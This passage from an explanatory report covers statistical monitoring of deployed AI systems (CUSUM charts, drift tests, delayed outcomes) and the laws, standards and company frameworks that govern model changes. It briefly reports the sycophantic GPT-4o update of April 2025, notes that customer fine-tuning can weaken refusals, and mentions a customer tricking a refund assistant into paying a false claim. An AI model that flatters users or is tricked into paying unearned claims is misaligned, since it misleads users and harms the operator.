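At one false alarm every 465 days, the chance of a false alarm in a given month is about 6%, compared with 79% for the daily test. The simple rule is slightly faster for large shifts, so teams often use both. After a repair or a release, a team can start the total at h/2 instead of zero. This cuts the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 to 6.4 days and reduces the time between false alarms only from 465 to 430 days.

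Results on more realistic data can be much less favourable. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, includes 48 runs covering 16 diseases. Each run has 40 successive windows of data, with an artificial shift at window 20.

| Threshold | Shifts detected | Median delay | Average windows between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 41 of 48 | 0 windows | 10 |
| 6σ | 40 of 48 | 1 window | 21 |
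| 8σ | 38 of 48 | 2 windows | 52 |

Doubling the threshold cut false alarms from 59 to 11 but caused the chart to miss three more shifts. The 59 false alarms at the original threshold came from only 11 runs, so an operator with one of those runs could face several. A team should therefore test its chart on its own past data before relying on textbook figures.

### Alarms for individual conversations

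When people or models grade conversations as they arrive, the team can update the total after each one. Suppose the fault rate is normally 2% and the team wants to catch a rise to 4%. Each faulty conversation adds log(0.04/0.02) = 0.693, and each one without a fault adds log(0.96/0.98) = −0.021. The team again resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative.

*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives a threshold of h = log γ for this kind of CUSUM, which keeps false alarms at least γ observations apart on average. For at most one false alarm per 100,000 conversations on average, h is 11.5. The expected delay after a real change is about h/D, where D is the average amount each new conversation then adds to the total. Here D = 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206, or 0.0079, so detection takes about 1,450 conversations. If the team instead designs the chart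 for a rise to 3% and that rise occurs, detection takes about 5,200 conversations.

*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) applies such a chart to companies that host open models, to detect when a once-reliable provider gets worse. It points out that the harm depends on how long detection takes, rather than how long the fault would otherwise have lasted.

A CUSUM chart will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising one. For example, the test can keep a running product that starts at 1 and is multiplied by the same likelihood ratios, 2 for each faulty conversation and 0.98 for each sound one, with no lower limit. If the fault rate stays at 2%, the chance that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). So an alarm threshold of 20 keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, no matter how often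 the team checks.

This protection can slow detection. In the example, the product will typically be tiny after 10,000 normal conversations, and it will then take about 8,400 conversations at the higher fault rate to reach 20. The CUSUM avoids this delay because its total cannot fall below zero. Anytime-valid tests are better suited to short sequences with a clear beginning. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes one, E-valuator, that checks a model's work after each step and limits the chance of ever flagging a successful attempt.

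Most of these calculations assume that observations are independent. If failures rise every Saturday, a chart with one fixed baseline will raise a false alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for departures from the values predicted from past data. In the simplest case, the team subtracts the usual rate for that day of the week before updating the chart.

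### Changed inputs and worse performance

An alarm about users' requests answers a different question from an alarm about the quality of answers. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose separate tests. The first asks whether the data come from the same distribution before and after deployment:

H₀: p₀ = p₁

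The second asks whether performance M has fallen by more than a tolerable amount τ:

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

In each case, H₀ is the assumption that the team keeps unless the data contradict it. Under the paper's procedure, a team that finds a significant shift in the data runs the performance test, and if it finds a significant loss, it looks for the patients affected. The paper also proposes testing whether errors have moved between groups, because average accuracy can hide such changes.

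Dolin and colleagues designed this framework for models that predict medical outcomes and explicitly exclude language models. Testing a chatbot's performance only after its inputs change would be risky, because a new system prompt or a serving fault can make answers worse while users ask the same things. The performance test also lacks the safeguard of a non-inferiority test, so an operator that grades very few answers will seldom receive an alarm.

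A team can test for changed inputs by training a classifier to tell old messages from new ones. For example, it could take 5,000 messages from last month and 5,000 from this week, train the classifier on half of them and test it on the rest. If the two periods do not differ, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time, with a standard error of 0.7 points. An accuracy of 53% would be strong evidence of a shift. Reading the messages that the classifier most confidently labels as new can show what changed, which might be a new kind of fraud or a harmless change such as holiday greetings.

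Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, used census records to compare five tests for detecting changed inputs. Each simulated day had a batch of records. In some runs, Singh gradually increased people's ages over ten days. The table gives averages for batches of 200 records.

| Method | False-alarm days in 30 | Days to detect a 10-year shift | Days to detect a 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|
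| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.2 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Population stability index | 1.6 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.2 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Classifier | 0.4 | Not detected | 6.4 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0 | Not detected | Not detected |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the values of one feature at a time, did best overall, but its false-alarm count is suspiciously low. A single daily test at the 5% level should produce about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and testing all 14 features separately should produce many more. The exact figures may therefore not carry over to another system.

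Batch size made the largest difference to the population stability index, which divides values into bins and adds up (q − p) × log(q/p), where p and q are a bin's old and new shares. With batches of 50 records, random variation caused a false alarm on all 30 days. With ten bins and a large reference set, the index averages about 9/n for batches of n records even if nothing has changed. That is 0.18 for 50 records, close to the usual alarm threshold of 0.2, and 0.045 for 200.

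### When outcomes arrive late or never

Tests of performance need correct outcomes, which may take weeks to arrive. Suppose 2% of the refund assistant's decisions eventually lead to a successful appeal, and 40% of those appeals succeed within a week. The rate for week-old decisions will be only 0.8%, so the latest version will look better than older ones even if it performs the same. A fair comparison uses the rate for earlier decisions when they were also a week old. If the new version has a rate of 1.2% at that age, its final rate will be about 3%, provided that customers appeal as quickly as before.

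A substitute outcome can give an earlier warning. Hospitals sometimes use readmission within 30 days in place of outcomes at 90 days. Dolin and colleagues caution that such substitutes can be noisy and become less reliable over time. For example, if the assistant starts telling customers to wait ten days before appealing, early appeals will fall even if its decisions get worse.

Some methods try to detect harm without knowing any outcomes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) tested one of these, D3M, on hospital data. D3M looks at disagreement between predictive models. It aims to raise few alarms about harmless shifts, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) argues should not trigger costly intervention. Disagreement is a less reliable sign of harm when the correct answer changes. If the shop shortens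 its refund period, every model that learned the old rule may give the same wrong answer.

The shop never learns of some other outcomes. Customers who accept a wrongful refusal don't appeal, so counting successful appeals misses them. The shop can have people review a small random sample of all refusals every week, including undisputed ones, and plot the error rate on a CUSUM chart. If a model does the reviewing, the team must also correct for the model's errors, as the section on sampling and grading explains.

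## What laws, standards and company policies require

Operators decide for themselves whether to use most of the tests and alarms described so far. Laws limit that choice mainly for systems in sensitive fields, such as medicine and hiring, and for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. A shop's refund assistant normally falls outside both groups, so these laws would not require the shop to retest it after changing its system prompt.

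### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024 and sets its strictest rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. The organisation that uses the system, such as an employer, is the deployer.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original date, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

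Article 72 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act will require providers to monitor their systems after sale. Standard Intelligence's *Post Market Monitoring*, a compliance guide, summarises the duty as collecting and analysing data from deployers and other sources throughout the system's lifetime, in proportion to its risks. The monitoring must follow a written plan, which *Chapter IX* of the Act makes part of the system's technical documentation, and is meant to reveal any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Article 72 itself sets no sample size, tolerable error rate or testing schedule. Regulators can demand the documentation, but the public has no general right to see it.

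Deployers must monitor the system according to its instructions, pass relevant findings to the provider and keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months. For example, an employer might notice that the software has begun to rank applicants with foreign degrees lower, a change the provider could not see from its own tests.

After a "substantial modification", the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. A change counts as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A customer who makes such a change takes on the provider's duties.

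This definition is hard to apply without testing. If the provider of the hiring software fine-tunes its model on harmless examples, whether the change affects compliance depends on whether the rankings have become less accurate or less fair. The provider can find that out only by comparing the old and new versions, so in practice it needs a regression test to decide whether the law requires a full assessment. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on how companies along the supply chain should divide their responsibilities, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank CERRE.

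Systems already on the market when the rules take effect generally have to comply only after their design changes significantly. A provider could therefore avoid the new duties for years by keeping an old design, even if the system's users and their requests change completely.

### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has a way to avoid a new review for every planned update. Congress gave it the power in December 2022 to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes and the tests they must pass. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, published in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, sets out a process that works roughly as follows:

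1. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make.
2. It writes a protocol for each one, covering the data, the retraining, the tests, the pass marks and the way it will deliver the update.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the application to sell the device.
5. After authorisation, the manufacturer makes a planned change, runs the agreed tests and records the results.
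6. If the change passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. If it fails, the plan does not permit its release.

Suppose a program detects strokes in brain scans from one maker's scanners, and its plan allows retraining it for scanners from a second maker. The protocol calls for testing the retrained program on 300 scans of confirmed strokes from the new scanners, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate must be at least 90%. If the program finds 282 of the strokes (94%), the interval starts at 91.3% and the update passes. If it finds 276 (92%), the interval starts at 88.9% and the update fails, although the measured rate is above 90%. The pass mark is fixed before testing, so the manufacturer cannot lower it after seeing a disappointing result. A real protocol would also limit false alarms on scans without strokes.

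The FDA reviews the plan before approving it, while the manufacturer keeps the results of later tests in its records, which the agency can inspect. The plan must keep the device within its intended use and can cover only changes the manufacturer foresees. A device built on a hosted language model fits this scheme badly if the host can alter the serving software without notice, because the manufacturer cannot test a change before release without knowing about it.

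Under the EU's AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning after sale do not count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in the original assessment.

### General-purpose models in the EU

Since August 2025, the AI Act has imposed separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models that pose a risk of large-scale harm, which the Act calls "systemic risk".

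Under this chapter, a developer sends the AI Office a report on each model's risks, tests and safeguards. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. The code's examples of such grounds include further training, access to new tools, more computing power per answer, a material change in how people use the model, and serious incidents. When the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a new risk assessment before releasing the change.

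The code also requires developers to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed. Between full assessments, developers must run lighter tests at points they choose, and they must monitor the model after release. The triggers for an update are unusually broad, since they include changes in tools and users as well as in weights. However, the developer judges whether a change is material, and outsiders may see only a summary of the report.

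### Frontier-model laws in three US states

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The table draws on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

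| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

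All three laws require a public report before or at the release of a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Under section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code, the basic report gives the release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts, but no test results. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state a summary of risks from internal use, by default every three months.

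California lets large developers decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they make this decision, review the framework every year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. A company that promises a new assessment after "significant" changes therefore has more legal leeway than one that names a measurable threshold. New York General Business Law's *Transparency requirements* (2026) uses the same trigger for a new report but requires developers to describe their methods "in detail".

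The laws also focus on catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Even if one of them had covered the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, and OpenAI had classed that update as a substantial modification, OpenAI could have left sycophancy out of the required risk summaries. The word limits that Anthropic added to Claude Code a year later changed the product rather than the model, so they would be even less likely to trigger a report.

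Companies that only use, host or build on another company's model are not frontier developers under New York's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). They often see failures first, but the law does not require them to report those failures. New York has opened registration for large developers, and its attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November 2026 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

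The public learns less about what happens after release than about what a developer reports at release. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, although the state can share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York exempts its incident reports too. From 2028, it will publish annual anonymised totals, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

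Illinois also requires a yearly audit by someone with no financial tie to the developer. The auditor will have access to unredacted documents and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The audit covers compliance and internal controls, so the auditor need not repeat any test of a model. Models can also change several times between audits; chat-latest, for example, changed four times in the second half of 2026. An auditor could still check whether the developer had applied its own criteria to each change, which outsiders cannot do from published reports.

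### Triggers in company safety frameworks

Because the state laws rely on companies' own frameworks, the wording of the triggers in those frameworks matters. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind first published their frameworks voluntarily and have rewritten them several times. Earlier versions show three quite different approaches, two of which use "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it.

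| Framework | What prompted a new assessment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | At least four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A new frontier model, a much more capable agent, an update with unexpectedly large gains, or a significant change in how people can use an existing model |
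| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024 | Six times the effective compute, or three months of progress in fine-tuning |

Numerical triggers are easier to check, but the result depends on which earlier version the company uses for comparison. Suppose every update multiplies effective compute by 1.5. If the company compares each version with the one before it, no update reaches a fourfold increase. If it compares each version with the last one it fully assessed, as Anthropic's rule did, the fourth update triggers an assessment, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.1. The limit on accumulated fine-tuning serves the same purpose for changes that use little compute.

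OpenAI's approach can cover changes that a compute threshold misses. Fine-tuning by customers adds almost no compute, but the experiments described earlier show that it can greatly weaken a model's refusals. The drawback is that what counts as "significant" is a matter of judgement, and the people who decide work for a company that wants to release the product.

Companies have since moved away from fixed numbers. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version promised regular testing of its most powerful models. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new policy centred on risk reports every three to six months. Scheduled reports keep small changes from accumulating indefinitely without review, but a fault that appears just after one report may go unexamined for months unless something else prompts a test.

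All three frameworks deal with severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, so a new version that gives worse refund advice would not trigger any of them.

### What NIST found unsettled

A regulator that wanted to write more precise monitoring rules would find little agreement to build on. NIST asked practitioners what makes monitoring difficult, and Rao and colleagues reported the answers in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025, one with 33 attendees from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts, and one with 157 people from NIST's AI consortium. It sorts monitoring into six categories, shown here with examples for the refund assistant.

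| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still apply the refund policy correctly? |
| Operational | Does it answer quickly at busy times? |
| Human factors | Do customers understand its answers? |
| Security | Can a customer trick it into paying a false claim? |
| Compliance | Does it respect consumer law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it treat some groups of customers worse? |

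Practitioners in the workshops said they lacked trusted standards for methods and tools. They did not know which commercial tools had been assessed, and several were unsure what to measure. They also wanted baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. One attendee asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?", and practitioners disagreed about whether to test on a schedule, after particular events, or both.

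The statistical methods in earlier sections can determine sample sizes and alarm thresholds, but not how large a drop in performance a hospital or a shop should tolerate. A universal standard is difficult, possibly because metrics differ so much between uses. Attendees at the workshops complained that these differences kept them from building common tools.

NIST AI 800-4 imposes no requirements. It collects opinions and excerpts, so it cannot show how common each problem is, and its literature search ended in June 2025. Fewer excerpts concerned operational and compliance monitoring than the other categories, which may mean that these problems are smaller or only that fewer participants and papers dealt with them.

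### What developers and deployers each know

Even with agreed methods, no single organisation has all the information it needs. The developer knows when it changed the weights, the safety classifiers or the request router. The deployer knows its prompts, tools and documents, and may learn weeks later whether an answer was right. For example, if a shop deploys an AI system and refund errors rise, the shop cannot tell whether the developer changed something, and the developer does not know that the refunds were wrong.

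According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, a developer does not know how its model is being used unless a deployer monitors that use and shares what it learns. Models with downloadable weights are even harder to oversee, because the developer may not know who runs them and cannot recall them.

It is also unclear who should act. Workshop attendees asked who is responsible for fixing an incident, and whether the person who finds a fault has the power to do anything about it. A shop can edit its prompt or restore an old document, but it cannot repair a compiler bug on the host's servers. Each party could sensibly test the changes it controls and tell the other about any that affect it. The deployer would also test the complete product, since only the deployer has all its parts.

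European law requires some exchange of information between AI developers and their customers. Developers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on them documentation of the model's capabilities and limits, and keep it up to date. For high-risk systems, deployers will have to send relevant observations to the provider. The state laws require no comparable exchange. The reports they require go to the public or to officials, and a customer may learn nothing about a change that the developer considers too small to report.

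### Should sharing be mandatory?

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue in *Position* (2024) that governments should collect and connect information on how companies integrate and use models, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents and effects follow. Each kind of information is weak evidence alone, but connecting them could show whether a particular use of AI causes a particular harm. The paper cites information sharing in other industries as a precedent.

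Suppose 50 shops use the same hosted model, each has 1,000 refund conversations a week, and an update raises the error rate from 2% to 2.5%. A typical shop would see 25 errors a week instead of 20, a rise only slightly larger than the normal variation of about 4.4. Together, the shops would see 1,250 instead of 1,000, a rise about eight times the normal variation of 31. An organisation that pooled all 50 counts would almost certainly detect the fault, which no shop could reliably detect from one week of its own data. This assumes that the shops define errors in the same way and that no shared event, such as a holiday sale, explains the rise.

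One objection is cost. Attendees at NIST's workshops described monitoring as expensive, especially when agents perform long tasks or people have to check the results, and some organisations avoid it for that reason. Sending weekly totals costs little, but somebody must first grade the conversations. A duty that suits a large bank could be excessive for a small shop, so it would make sense to exempt small deployers or limit the duty to risky uses.

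Privacy is a stronger objection to sharing full records than to sharing totals. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and contracts with business customers may also forbid sharing them. Removing names is not always enough, because the time and details of an incident can identify the person involved. Totals avoid most of these problems but can hide rare and severe cases, which investigators need to read in full. Records of those cases should be shared under restrictions like the ones that already limit who can study live conversations.

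Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Rao and colleagues report that much relevant information is proprietary and that firms have little incentive to disclose facts that make them look bad. The state laws let developers redact published documents, but developers must describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the full version for five years. Confidential reports to the state give officials information that competitors cannot see. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators to pass such reports securely between states. That would help officials compare incidents, but it would not warn the shops that rely on the model.

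These objections are strong against a duty to hand over all conversations or the details of a model's design, but much weaker against a narrower duty. Under the narrower duty, hosts would announce the date and general nature of each change that could affect answers, and larger deployers would return error counts for each model version. A host could say that it had updated its safety classifiers without revealing how they work, and customers would know when to re-run their tests. Notice of security fixes might need to be delayed so that it did not help attackers.

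Error counts that companies are required to report can be misleading. A company that grades 10,000 random conversations and finds 90 errors would look worse than one that waits for complaints and reports three, even if the second company's system fails more often. To avoid rewarding companies for not checking, a reporting rule would have to require them to disclose how many conversations they checked and how they chose them.
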